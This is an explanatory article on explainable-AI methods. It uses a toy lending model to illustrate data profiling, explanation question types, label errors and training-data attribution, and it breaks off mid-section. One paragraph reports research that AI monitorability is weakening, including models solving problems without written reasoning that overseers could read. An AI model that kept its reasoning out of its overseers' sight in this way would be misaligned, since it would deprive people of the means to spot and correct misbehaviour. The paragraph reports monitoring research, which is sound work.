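# Explainable AI methods: data profiling, visualisation, feature influence and counterfactual explanations

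## What explainable AI explains and which questions it answers

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that aims to make AI systems understandable to people. The name dates from the time of expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe present work as a second wave that followed the spread of machine learning. They distinguish a narrow sense of the term, which covers only how a model works, from a broad sense, which also covers the data behind it, its accuracy and its uncertainty. People affected by a decision usually need the broad sense, because they may doubt the data as well as how the model used it.

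A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases, called training data, for turning inputs into an output. Each input is a feature, such as an applicant's income. The output for a new case is called a prediction, even when it isn't about the future, so credit scores, diagnoses and spam labels on emails are all predictions. Some models can be written on one line. Others, such as deep neural networks, combine their inputs through millions of numbers or more, and a person who could see all those numbers would still not know why the model turned an applicant down. Researchers call such models opaque, or black boxes.

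Different people want explanations for different purposes. Liao and Varshney list developers who need to find faults, managers deciding whether to adopt a system, professionals who use its output, people whose lives it affects, and regulators. They add that a person's role does not determine which explanation they need. A doctor may want an overview of a risk model when first using it, and the details of one patient's score a month later.

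### A small lending model

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three features: income, debt, and whether the applicant has spent two years or more in the same job. Income and debt are in thousands. The model is:

score = income − debt + 10 (the 10 only for two years or more in the job)

The lender approves a loan if the score is at least 25. The training data are four past applicants:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Two years in job | Score | Result at a threshold of 25 |
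|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 30 | 10 | yes | 30 | approval |
| P2 | 50 | 20 | yes | 40 | approval |
| P3 | 30 | 10 | no | 20 | refusal |
| P4 | 50 | 20 | no | 30 | approval |

The mean of the four scores is 30. Ana applies with an income of 40, a debt of 25 and less than two years in her job. Her score is 40 − 25 + 0 = 15, and the lender refuses her. Her score is 10 points below the threshold and 15 below the mean.

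Real credit models have many more features and cases, but this one is small enough that anyone can check an explanation against the formula, something users of an opaque model cannot do.

The formula reproduces all four past scores, but other formulas do too. For example, half the income, plus 5, plus 10 for two years in the job, also gives 30, 40, 20 and 30. This formula ignores debt and would give Ana a score of 25, which is enough for a loan. A description of the four records therefore cannot explain her refusal without some information about the model.

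### Local and global, readable and post-hoc

A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as Ana's 15. A global explanation describes how the model behaves as a whole. The lending model adds income, subtracts debt and gives a bonus for time in the job, and anyone can apply that formula by hand to explain any single prediction. A global explanation of an opaque model has to leave things out to be short enough to read, and it may omit whatever decided Ana's case. Some researchers treat the study of altered inputs as a separate kind of explanation, while others, as Liao and Varshney note, count it as local because it concerns how the model behaves close to one case.

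A lender can obtain explanations by choosing a model that people can read directly, such as a weighted sum, a list of if-then rules or a short decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions). It can instead choose an opaque model and use a separate technique to compute explanations after training. These are called post-hoc explanations.

The argument for a readable model is that it serves as its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe it. Most post-hoc techniques only approximate the model, so they can miss unusual cases and, at worst, describe a calculation that the model does not perform. Opaque models predict better for many tasks, which is the standard objection to readable ones. However, Liao and Varshney point to research in which readable models performed comparably, especially on well-structured data with meaningful features, such as many credit records. Developers still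 choose opaque models, sometimes for a real gain in accuracy and sometimes because these models need less feature preparation or come ready-made. Readability also has limits, since a decision tree with thousands of branches is readable only in principle, and a photograph cannot be reduced to a handful of meaningful features as easily as a credit record. Liao and Varshney also defend approximate explanations, arguing that a rough rule may be enough for someone who wants to anticipate a model's outputs, though not for someone diagnosing a fault. This is reasonable as long as the person knows that the rule is rough, and Liao and Varshney hold developers responsible for making that clear.

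Post-hoc techniques also differ in the access they require. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs. An auditor could resubmit Ana's application with different incomes and note each score, without seeing the formula. A model-specific method uses the internals of one type of model, such as the branches of a decision tree. Model-agnostic methods suit outsiders and can be used on different models, but they cannot distinguish two models that give the same outputs on every case the auditor tries.

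Two other lines of research try to show what an AI system is doing. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to establish which internal components of a neural network perform which steps of a computation. Most XAI methods relate a prediction to the inputs or the training data without examining the intermediate steps. The other approach is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described this as an imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity to spot an intention to misbehave. The chain of thought has since become a weaker guide. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reported in December that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than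 the institute's researchers expected, according to their technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. One reason is that models can do more without writing it down. According to the institute's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's own researchers, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. Ana's lender has no written reasoning to read, because its model returns only a number.

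### Four families of methods

*Applied Machine Learning Explainability Techniques* (Bhattacharya, 2022), a textbook for practitioners, sorts explainable AI methods into four families: knowledge extraction, result visualisation, influence-based methods and example-based methods.

Knowledge extraction means drawing information out of the data, mainly through summary statistics. Bhattacharya mentions means, medians, measures of spread and charts of how features vary together, and regards them as a model-agnostic form of explanation because they indicate what range of outcomes to expect. This stretches the meaning of "explanation", since the lender's formula and the alternative that ignores debt share the same four records, and therefore the same statistics, but lead to opposite decisions about Ana.

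Result visualisation covers plots of a model's outputs, including comparisons with earlier values. Bhattacharya also includes surrogate models, which are simple models that an analyst fits to a complex model's outputs and interprets in its place. The main weakness of these methods, which Bhattacharya acknowledges, is that they depend entirely on the outputs, so they may not reveal a fault in the data or in how the developers built the model.

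Influence-based methods score each feature by how much it contributes to a prediction or to the model's performance. Bhattacharya illustrates their value with an imagined classifier that tells wolves from huskies with more than 95% accuracy. An influence-based method shows that the classifier relies mostly on the background of the photographs, which can't be inferred from its accuracy alone.

Example-based methods explain a prediction using particular cases. According to Bhattacharya, they assume that similarities between a present case and a past one can explain what a black box does. The lender could show Ana the record of P3, the only past applicant with a score below 25. But the choice of example matters because P4, who scored high enough for approval, is just as close to Ana on income, closer on debt, and also has less than two years in the job. Example-based methods also include counterfactual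 explanations, which describe a changed version of the input that would have led to a different output. For example, if Ana had two years in her job, she would score 25 and get the loan.

The families overlap because they are defined by different criteria. Knowledge extraction is defined by what it examines, the data, and result visualisation by how it presents results. A chart of the lender's score against income could count as visualisation or as a measure of influence. Training-data attribution, which estimates how much individual past cases changed a prediction, doesn't clearly fit any family because it concerns the data but also needs the model. The scheme works well enough for classifying techniques, but it is less helpful for choosing one to answer a particular question.

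### Nine kinds of question

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) matches XAI techniques to the questions they can answer. The team first reviewed surveys of XAI techniques and listed the forms of explanation a user would see, such as a ranking of features or a similar case. They then compared this list with the types of question that Lim and Dey had collected from the public about context-aware applications, which respond to a user's surroundings. The how, why, why not and what if types carried over directly. Existing techniques could also address two more, which the team named "how to be that" and "how to still be this". Four other experts reviewed the matches between techniques and questions. Finally, the team added input, output and performance to cover descriptive information about a model.

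Several of the nine questions are easy to confuse. Ana asks a "why" question if she wants to know what produced her score of 15. She asks a "why not" question if she expected approval and wants to know what prevented it, and the answer can leave out everything that made no difference. She asks a "what if" question to find out what a particular change would do. For example, an income of 45 would give her a score of 20, and the lender would still refuse her. She asks a "how to be that" question to find out which change, usually the smallest, would get her approved. Cutting her debt from 25 to 15 would be enough. She asks a "how to still be this" question to find out how much could change without altering the decision. Her income could rise to just under 50, with nothing else different, and the lender would still refuse her.

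The field's vocabulary does not follow these divisions closely. Bhattacharya connects interpretability with "how" questions and explainability with "why" questions, then uses the two words interchangeably.

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), a later guide for designers, suggests techniques for all nine categories, including the three left out when techniques were matched to questions in 2020. Neither team uses Bhattacharya's families, so the last column below puts each technique they list in the family that best fits Bhattacharya's descriptions. Some placings are a matter of judgement.

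| Question | Ana's version | Techniques suggested | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Which past applicants did the lender use? | Description of the data's source, size, coverage and possible biases | Knowledge extraction |
| Output | What does a score of 15 mean, and what is it for? | Documentation of the system's scope and proper use | Knowledge extraction, in part |
| Performance | How often is the score misleading? | Accuracy measures; uncertainty of each prediction | Result visualisation, in part |
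| How | How does the model score people in general? | Ranking of features; imitation by rules or a decision tree | Influence-based; result visualisation |
| Why | Why did I score 15? | Weight of each feature in this case; similar past cases | Influence-based; example-based |
| Why not | Why did I not get approval? | Features that keep the result as it is; cases with the other result | Example-based |
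| What if | What would I score with an income of 45? | Plots of the output as one feature changes | Influence-based; result visualisation |
| How to be that | What would get me approval? | Smallest changes that alter the result | Example-based |
| How to still be this | What could change and leave me refused? | Rules or ranges that guarantee the result; different cases with the same result | Example-based; result visualisation |

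Some techniques also answer questions outside their own row. A decision tree that imitates the whole model can often answer why, why not and what if questions as well, although Liao, Gruen and Miller caution that it may not cover every individual case. The suggestions in the output and performance rows are largely ordinary documentation and test results, which a developer has to write down or measure and which no explanation technique can generate.

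One person may need several rows of the table at once. Liao, Pribić and colleagues tried their approach on a hospital system for predicting events such as unplanned admissions, and collected 54 questions from nine doctors and research nurses. One participant with long experience of AI asked twelve questions that no single family in the table fully covers, including why a patient was at risk, whether adjusting the patient's care might help, and which medical conditions appeared in the training data.

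The categories have had some testing, with mixed results. Liao, Gruen and Miller used them as prompts in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM, most of whom worked on different AI products. The interviews yielded 170 questions that users had asked or might ask, and 124 of them fitted the categories. The team set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product. Many of the remaining 24 concerned topics such as how a system would change over time. Practitioners often ranked why and why not at the top and repeatedly put performance at the bottom. They mentioned only three user questions about altered inputs (what if and the two "how to" categories). This may be weak evidence about demand, since few commercial products offered such explanations and users seldom ask for a feature they have never seen.

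The same interviews showed that explaining why a model made a prediction does not always explain why it did not make a different one. One practitioner had used LIME, a technique that scores the features behind a single prediction, in a tool for forecasting clothing sales. The tool could attribute a forecast of poor sales to a boot cut, but its list of features did not help the practitioner find out whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

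All of this evidence came from designers at one company, speaking on behalf of users, and the first version of the categories reflected what existing techniques could do. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) studied users directly, recording 12 art historians thinking aloud as they searched museum collections with an AI image-retrieval tool. The researchers found the categories useful but added 11 questions, including what a particular button does, which museum a picture comes from and who is responsible for the system. They also had trouble telling some of the original questions apart, and often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?"

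Research effort is uneven across the nine categories too. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier surveys of the field in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* and found that most concentrate on explaining predictions, while only a few deal with explaining the data. Ana would find many published methods for explaining why she scored 15, but much less on how to examine the four records behind the model.

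## Data profiling: describing what a model learned from

Data profiling means examining a dataset to find out what it contains. The term comes from database research. Abedjan, Golab and Naumann (2015), in *Profiling Relational Data*, define it as the "set of activities and processes to determine the metadata about a given dataset". Metadata are facts about data, such as the number of records, the highest value in a column or the share of empty cells, and together they make up a data profile. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of data preparation with language models, expresses the same idea as a function that takes a dataset D and returns a collection of metadata M = {m₁, …, mₖ}. Neither definition involves the trained model, so a profile of the lender's four records would be the same whatever model the lender built from them.

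Profiling overlaps with exploratory data analysis. Foorthuis (2026), in *Data Quality Assessments*, groups the two because both start without fixed rules about what the data should look like, but distinguishes them by the work they require. Profiling software computes a standard set of results and requires little training to use. In exploratory analysis, a person chooses what to plot or query, looks at the result and decides what to try next. Abedjan and colleagues define profiling more broadly and include even "eyeballing" a spreadsheet.

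Dataset documentation differs from a profile in that its contents come from people who know the data's history. The best-known form is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed. *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) describes a datasheet as covering matters such as why and how a dataset was created, what it consists of, what it is for and who maintains it. Abedjan and colleagues generally assume that a profiler has only the dataset to work from. A profile could therefore show that all four of the lender's applicants came from one branch only if the table had a column for the branch. A datasheet could include this fact even without that column, but it could also be wrong or out of date, and a profile can be used to check the parts that concern the data's contents.

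### Profiling the four loan records

The table below profiles the lender's training data and compares Ana's application with it.

| Check | P1 to P4 | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 to 50, mean 40 | 40, inside the range |
| Debt | 10 to 20, mean 15 | 25, above the range |
| Two years in job | two yes, two no | no |
| Missing values | none | none |
| Duplicate records | none | none |
| Results | three approvals, one refusal | refusal |
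| Income and debt together | debt = half of income − 5 | debt is 10 higher than this |

An analyst usually starts with the type and range of each column. If some clerks had entered an income as 40 and others as 40,000, the range would reveal the mistake. The lender's columns have no such problem. Debt runs from 10 to 20, so Ana owes more than anyone on record. Kulikowski (2026), in *Reading the Data Back*, distinguishes a value domain, the set of values a column may hold, from an empirical profile, which describes the values actually observed. If the lender accepts applications with any debt from 0 to 100, Ana's debt is valid, but her score is an extrapolation because the model has applied a pattern outside the range of cases it came from.

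Missing values are easy to count when cells are empty, but some are disguised as ordinary entries. Abedjan and colleagues give the example of an online form where people in a hurry leave the US state set to Alabama, the first entry in the list. One way to look for this is to compare the records marked "Alabama" with the whole dataset. People who skipped the question should resemble a random sample of everyone, while real Alabamians probably would not. Software can also mistake a genuine value for a missing one. Kulikowski profiled data on hate crimes in India in which one column held the difference between two counts. A value of −1 was a genuine result in that column, but the profiler's usual rule would have removed it as a code for a missing value.

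Duplicate records give one case extra weight. If the lender had stored P3 twice, refusals would make up two records in five instead of one in four, and the mean score would fall from 30 to 28. P1 and P3 have the same income and debt, but they are not duplicates because they differ on time in the job.

Class balance is the share of records with each outcome. Here it is three approvals to one refusal, so a rule that approved everyone would match three of the four results while giving no information about whom to refuse. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when one outcome is rare.

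Outliers are values far from the rest. Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues (2026) define 35 types of fault in tables in *A Catalog of Data Errors*. They separate data errors, where the stored value differs from the real one, from error indicators, which only suggest that something is wrong. They class outliers as indicators. Foorthuis also warns that unusual values may be correct, and suggests asking people who know the processes behind the data. If the lender added Ana's application to its records, her debt would be the highest in the column. Deleting that value as an outlier would remove the only evidence about applicants who owe more than 20.

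The next step is to look at columns together. Income and debt have a correlation of exactly 1 in the four records, because debt always equals half of income minus 5. This is a functional dependency, where the value in one column determines the value in another. Abedjan and colleagues caution that a dependency may exist by chance and mean nothing. That is quite possible here, since the records contain only two different pairs of income and debt, and a straight line passes through any two points. Ana does not fit the line, which would give a debt of 15 for her income of 40.

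Checking columns together can reveal unusual cases that checking each column's range would miss. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 would be inside both ranges and still unlike anyone in the records. But the number of possible column combinations roughly doubles with every added column, reaching 4,095 for a table of 12 columns. Abedjan and colleagues note that a single dataset can easily have thousands of functional dependencies, and that people don't have time to interpret most of them.

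Subgroup counts show how many records describe each kind of person. Two of the lender's past applicants had less than two years in their jobs, and the lender approved one and refused the other. Everything the records show about refusals in this group therefore comes from one person, P3. Training-data attribution estimates how much P3's record changed Ana's score. The table has no column for age or sex, so a profile cannot show whether an age group or one sex is missing.

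The last check is for label errors. A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to reproduce, here the score. Suppose a clerk had typed P3's score as 40 instead of 20. A range check would miss this, because 40 is also P2's correct score. Comparing records would help. Among applicants with two years in the job, the higher income and debt go with 10 more points, but among the other applicants the error would make them go with 10 fewer. The analyst would still need some reason to expect the same pattern in both groups.

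### What changes for images and text

Unlike a table, a photograph has no named columns such as income. Its raw values are the colour and brightness of each pixel, and their range reveals almost nothing about what the picture shows. Bhadauria and colleagues leave text documents out of their catalogue for tables. Abedjan, Golab and Naumann (2017) observed in an earlier tutorial, *Data Profiling*, that many existing methods could not adequately handle text and other non-tabular data.

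Analysts therefore profile the information attached to each item, such as its source, date, format and label, along with measurements that software can compute from the item itself. For text, Abedjan and colleagues mention the distribution of word lengths and the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. A low ratio may point to repetitive or copied text. According to Foorthuis, algorithms can also search for unusual items in text, images, audio and video. Language models can flag odd passages, but their results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and Foorthuis still advises human oversight.

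Simple counts can mislead. An early version of the explanation that Anik and Bunt tested described a dataset of 13,233 face images of 5,749 people, or about 2.3 images per person, so the number of images overstates the variety of faces. Subgroup counts are harder to produce because somebody has to annotate the images first. In the imagined case of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background, a count of wolves and huskies would have looked normal. Only a count of backgrounds for each animal could have revealed the problem, and few people would think to label backgrounds before they knew about it.

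### Different models from the same records

The dependency between income and debt has a serious consequence for Ana. Since debt equals half of income minus 5 in every record, a formula can replace one with the other and still give all four past applicants the right score. In the lender's model:

income − debt = income − (half of income − 5) = half of income + 5

Adding the 10 for time in the job gives the second model already mentioned, which ignores debt and would approve Ana.

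There are infinitely many other possibilities. For any number k, the following formula also fits the records:

score = income − debt + k × (debt − half of income + 5) + 10 (the 10 only for two years or more in the job)

The part in brackets is zero for every past applicant, so k doesn't affect their scores. For Ana it is 25 − 20 + 5 = 10, so her score is 15 + 10k.

| k | Formula, before the 10 for time in the job | P1 to P4 | Ana's score | Result |
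|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | income − debt | 30, 40, 20, 30 | 15 | refusal |
| 1 | half of income + 5 | 30, 40, 20, 30 | 25 | approval |
| 2 | debt + 10 | 30, 40, 20, 30 | 35 | approval |

The model in the last row raises an applicant's score for owing more. No sensible lender would want it, but the four records don't rule it out. One reliable score for an applicant whose debt didn't follow the same line would be enough to determine k, but even a thousand more applicants on that line would not.

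All of these models have the same data profile. The profile shows what a model could have learned, and it is a mistake to read it as a description of what the model did learn. Ana's actual score of 15 is enough to identify k = 0 within this family of formulas, but that score is an output of the model, not a fact about the training data.

The profile is still useful to her because it shows that the lender had no record of anyone with a debt like hers, and that the records cannot be used to separate the effect of debt from that of income. She could reasonably ask for a person to review the decision. Models that perform equally well can also disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity, and such disagreement may itself give a refused applicant grounds for a challenge.

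### How much do data faults matter?

Errors in a test set, the cases that developers keep back to measure a finished model, affect how good people believe the model is rather than what it learns. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Their software compared each label with the predictions of a model that had not been trained on that case, and flagged labels that looked improbable. For most of the test sets, five crowd workers then checked every flagged case, and for two very large ones they checked a sample. The researchers counted an error if fewer than three workers agreed with the original label.

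On average, about half of the flagged labels (51%) were wrong, so a flag is only a reason to check the label. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets. The figure was 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST, about 6% for the validation images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 10% for the sketches in QuickDraw. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the two image sets where the team tested this, but larger models tended to reproduce the wrong labels more often. On ImageNet, the small model ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by 6%.

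Later work suggests that the problem has spread to newer tests. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that error rates in test sets derived from ImageNet are 1.7 to 5.8 times higher than in ImageNet itself. Correcting errors affects some rankings more than others. For one difficult set of images, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that the rankings changed little after correction (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical). For tests where models turn ordinary questions into database queries, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports only a weak correlation, so the order of the systems changed substantially.

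Faults in training data are closer to Ana's situation. In *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, Maurino (2025) used a public dataset of 32,581 loans, about 22% of which ended in default. Maurino deliberately damaged the training data with wrong labels, duplicates, missing values, outliers or random noise, at rates of 30% and 50%, and tested the resulting models on clean data. The table gives the F1 scores of three of the models, rounded to two decimals. The F1 score combines the share of predicted defaults that were real with the share of real defaults that the model found, and a perfect model scores 1.

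| Training data | Linear discriminant analysis | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 30% wrong labels | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 50% wrong labels | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 30% duplicates | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 50% duplicates | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

Wrong labels made every listed model worse. This is expected at 50%, because swapping half of all yes-or-no labels at random leaves them with no information. It is much more surprising that most models improved with duplicates, some dramatically, since exact copies add nothing new. Maurino suggests that duplicates may help models to generalise, but the study does not test this. Most models also improved with missing values or outliers. The published tables give single figures or averages without margins of error, so it is hard to know how many of these gains would recur.

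A follow-up deals with this by repeating every experiment. Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, damaged 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the training values in question, with 30 runs for each combination of model, error type and feature. The Error Sensitivity Profile has three parts:

- the correlation between the amount of error and the model's performance, with its sign reversed so that a positive number means errors do harm
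- the average change in performance across all levels of error, as a share of performance on clean data
- the slope of each stretch over which performance steadily rises or falls.

Suppose a model's F1 score falls in a straight line from 0.80 with clean data to 0.72 with 80% errors. The first part is 1. The average loss is 0.04, so the second part is −0.04 ÷ 0.80 = −0.05, or a loss of 5%. The line has a single slope of −0.001 per percentage point of error.

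Maurino applied this to 14 types of model on two datasets, one of online shopping sessions and one of 1,000 German credit records, training about 51,200 models. Most faults made little difference. Only 44 of 728 combinations in the shopping data and 77 of 980 in the credit data produced a statistically significant change averaging more than 5%. The damage improved performance on average in 91% of these shopping cases and 86% of the credit cases. But one type of model, the stochastic gradient descent classifier, which is trained in small steps as it processes the data, accounted for 81 of the 121 cases. Much of the apparent benefit of bad data may therefore come from one unstable method.

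The two studies partly disagree. Wrong labels hurt every model in the first study, but in the follow-up a year later, only damaged features caused notable changes. Some features that mattered little to predictions on clean data caused large changes when they were damaged, so a ranking of features by importance is not a safe guide to which columns to clean.

### Explaining training data to the people affected

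Anik and Bunt asked whether ordinary users would find this kind of information meaningful. They turned the questions in datasheets into a short set of questions and answers about how a system's training data were collected, which groups they covered, what uses they suited and what problems they had. They first interviewed 17 people, 15 from outside machine learning and two experts. Nine did not know that such systems could be unfair, and one reasoned that computers are accurate and so must be fair. Sixteen thought the explanations could affect their trust in a system. The two experts worried that the public would not understand the information, or would use the list of known problems to complain.

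In the second study, 27 people looked at explanations for four imaginary systems. The explanations for a bail system and a system for recognising facial expressions contained obvious warning signs, such as small samples and unbalanced groups. Those for university admissions and speaker recognition described fairly balanced data. Participants then rated each system, with these median results:

| Judgement | Scale | Balanced data | Data with warning signs |
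|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6 to 42 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4 to 28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 1 to 7 | 5 | 4 |
| The explanation gave me an idea of the data | 1 to 7 | 6 | 6 |

The differences in trust, fairness and comfort were statistically significant. People found the explanations equally informative whether the news was good or bad. Beginners' ratings did not differ significantly from experts', but with groups of only eight to ten people, the study could have detected only a large difference.

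These figures probably overstate the effect of the explanations. The warning signs always appeared with the same two systems, and people may distrust a bail system more than a speaker-recognition system regardless of its data. The researchers also had no comparison group without explanations, used hypothetical decisions, and measured what people said rather than their actual behaviour.

The follow-up interviews are better evidence that people used the content of the explanations. All 27 interviewees said the explanations had affected their trust. For five, it was enough that an organisation had provided an explanation, but the other 22 pointed to its content. Two-thirds named the make-up of the training data by group as the most influential part. Two of the experts looked for their own group in the figures to judge whether a system would work for them, much as Ana might look for applicants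 with debts like hers.

Fairness was harder to judge. Twenty-one participants said the explanations helped at least somewhat, while six found them insufficient. Three of those six, all with machine learning experience, wanted to know which factors had led to the system's decisions, information that a description of the training data cannot provide.

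## Training-data attribution: which past cases shaped a prediction

Training-data attribution estimates how a prediction would change if a given training case were removed. Unlike a data profile, it takes into account the model and the training procedure. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied this approach to neural networks and also examined the effect of slightly changing a training case.

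Training-data attribution is different from finding the training cases that resemble the new one. A nearest-neighbour search finds the records closest to the new case, and a prototype is a case chosen as typical of a group. P4 is Ana's nearest neighbour among the lender's four records, and would be even if the lender had fitted a different formula to them. But a similar case may have had no effect on the model, and a case with a large effect may look quite different. For example, Koh and Liang studied a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and found that some training images of a 7 made it less confident that a new image of a 7 was a 7. Distance misses such effects because it ignores how badly the model fits each training case, which determines how strongly that case pushes the model to change, and how much the other cases limit that change.

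### Leave-one-out retraining

The direct way to measure how a past case shaped a prediction is to delete the case, retrain the model and compare the predictions. Suppose a lender estimates an applicant's risk of default as the mean outcome of four similar borrowers, two who repaid (0) and two who defaulted (1). The estimate is 0.5. Removing one borrower who defaulted lowers it to 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33, so that borrower had raised the estimate by 0.17. Removing one who repaid instead raises it to 0.67.

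For Ana, we assume that the lender's training procedure chooses the formula with income − debt whenever it fits the records. If the lender deletes P3, its only past refusal, the other three records still lead to the same formula, because P2 and P4 differ only in time in the job and are 10 points apart. Ana still scores 15, so P3's influence on her score is zero. The same is true of P1, P2 and P4, since any three of the records are enough to work out the fourth. But if the lender deletes both P3 and P4, it has no evidence that applicants with less than two years in the job should score lower. It might then give everyone the 10 points, and Ana would score 25 and get the loan.

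Leave-one-out can therefore give a score of zero to each of the cases that together decided an outcome. It also takes a lot of computation, because a dataset of a million cases requires a million retrainings. With neural networks, chance usually makes two training runs on the same data produce somewhat different models, and this difference can be larger than the effect of one case. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that even real retraining gave noisy results on ImageNet.

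### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removal without retraining. They use the loss, a measure of the model's error on a case, and the parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Instead of removing a training case z, the analyst calculates what would happen to the loss on a new case t if z counted very slightly more:

influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

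- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training case. It shows how the model's error on that case would change as each parameter moved.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how steeply the loss on all the training data curves as the parameters move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of one case into an actual movement of the parameters, which is small where the other cases hold them firmly in place.
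- ∇L(t) is the gradient of the loss on the new case, and converts that movement into a change in the error on t.

Removing one of n training cases is the same as lowering its weight by 1/n, so the estimated change in loss is the influence multiplied by −1/n.

The default estimate has only one parameter, the estimate itself, so the first part of the formula isn't needed. Let the loss for each borrower be the squared difference between the outcome and the estimate. For a borrower who defaulted, the gradient is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, and the Hessian is 2. Giving this borrower more weight therefore raises the estimate at a rate of 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Removing the borrower should change it by −0.5 ÷ 4 = −0.125, to 0.375. The true answer is 0.33, and the method misses it because it applies the rate for a tiny change in weight to removing a quarter of the data. With 400 borrowers, half of them defaulters,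 the estimated and true answers differ by about 0.000003.

The formula assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Simple models can meet both conditions. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the estimates for the 500 most influential images closely matched the results of actual retraining.

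Deep networks usually meet neither assumption. Their loss has many minima and flat regions, and developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The Hessian may then have no inverse, so analysts add a small number to it to make it invertible. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that such adjustments move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. According to Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, influence functions for neural networks approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response. Roughly, this is the result of adjusting the trained network to give one case less weight while keeping the network close to its current state, rather than training a new one without that case.

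Basu and colleagues found that, for a very small network trained on flower measurements, the rank correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small, but 0.51 without it. Widening a layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the estimates were also worse for deeper networks. These networks were tiny by present standards. The Hessian of a large network is too big to compute, so methods such as EK-FAC and TRAK approximate it, which introduces further error.

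### Following the training run, and Shapley values

Another approach tracks how each training step changes the loss on the new case. Suppose a new applicant will default, and the model currently estimates that risk at 0.4. If a training step on a borrower who defaulted raises the estimate to 0.5, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.25, and the method credits that borrower with an improvement of 0.11. If a step on a borrower who repaid then lowers the estimate back to 0.4, that borrower's credit is −0.11. TracIn, the best-known version, approximates these changes by comparing gradients at a few saved stages of training.

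This approach doesn't require a Hessian or a model trained to a minimum of its loss, which makes it easier to use with deep networks. But it describes only the training run that took place. It doesn't account for the possibility that, if the borrower had been absent, other defaulters might have moved the estimate to the same place later.

Data Shapley deals with cases that duplicate each other's information. It applies the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a total among contributors, to training cases. The analyst adds the cases one at a time in every possible order, notes how much each changes the result when it arrives, and takes the average. Suppose the lender assumes a risk of 0.5 when it has no records. A borrower who defaulted then changes the estimate by the following amounts:

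| Place in the order | Average change in the estimate |
|---|---|
| First | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.22 |
| Fourth | 0.17 |
| Average over all places | 0.31 |

Adding the borrower's record last gives the leave-one-out answer. The Shapley value is higher because the record matters more when fewer others are present. P3 would likewise get some credit for Ana's score, because its record changes the score whenever P4 has not yet been added.

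The calculation covers every subset of the data, which means 16 subsets for four cases and more than a million for 20. Analysts instead sample random orders in which to add the cases, but each step still needs a newly trained model or a substitute for one. The average also includes models trained on only a handful of cases. Deep networks trained on so few cases are close to useless, and their behaviour may differ from that of the finished network.

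Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) write in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that estimates from Shapley values, loss tracing and approximate influence functions have often poorly matched the results of actually retraining neural networks.

### How well the estimates predict real retraining

Researchers usually test an attribution method by deleting a random group of cases, perhaps 1% of the training data, then retraining the model and recording its loss on a chosen test case. They repeat this with many different groups and calculate the rank correlation between the losses the method predicted and the actual losses. The correlation is 1 for a perfect method and about 0 for guessing.

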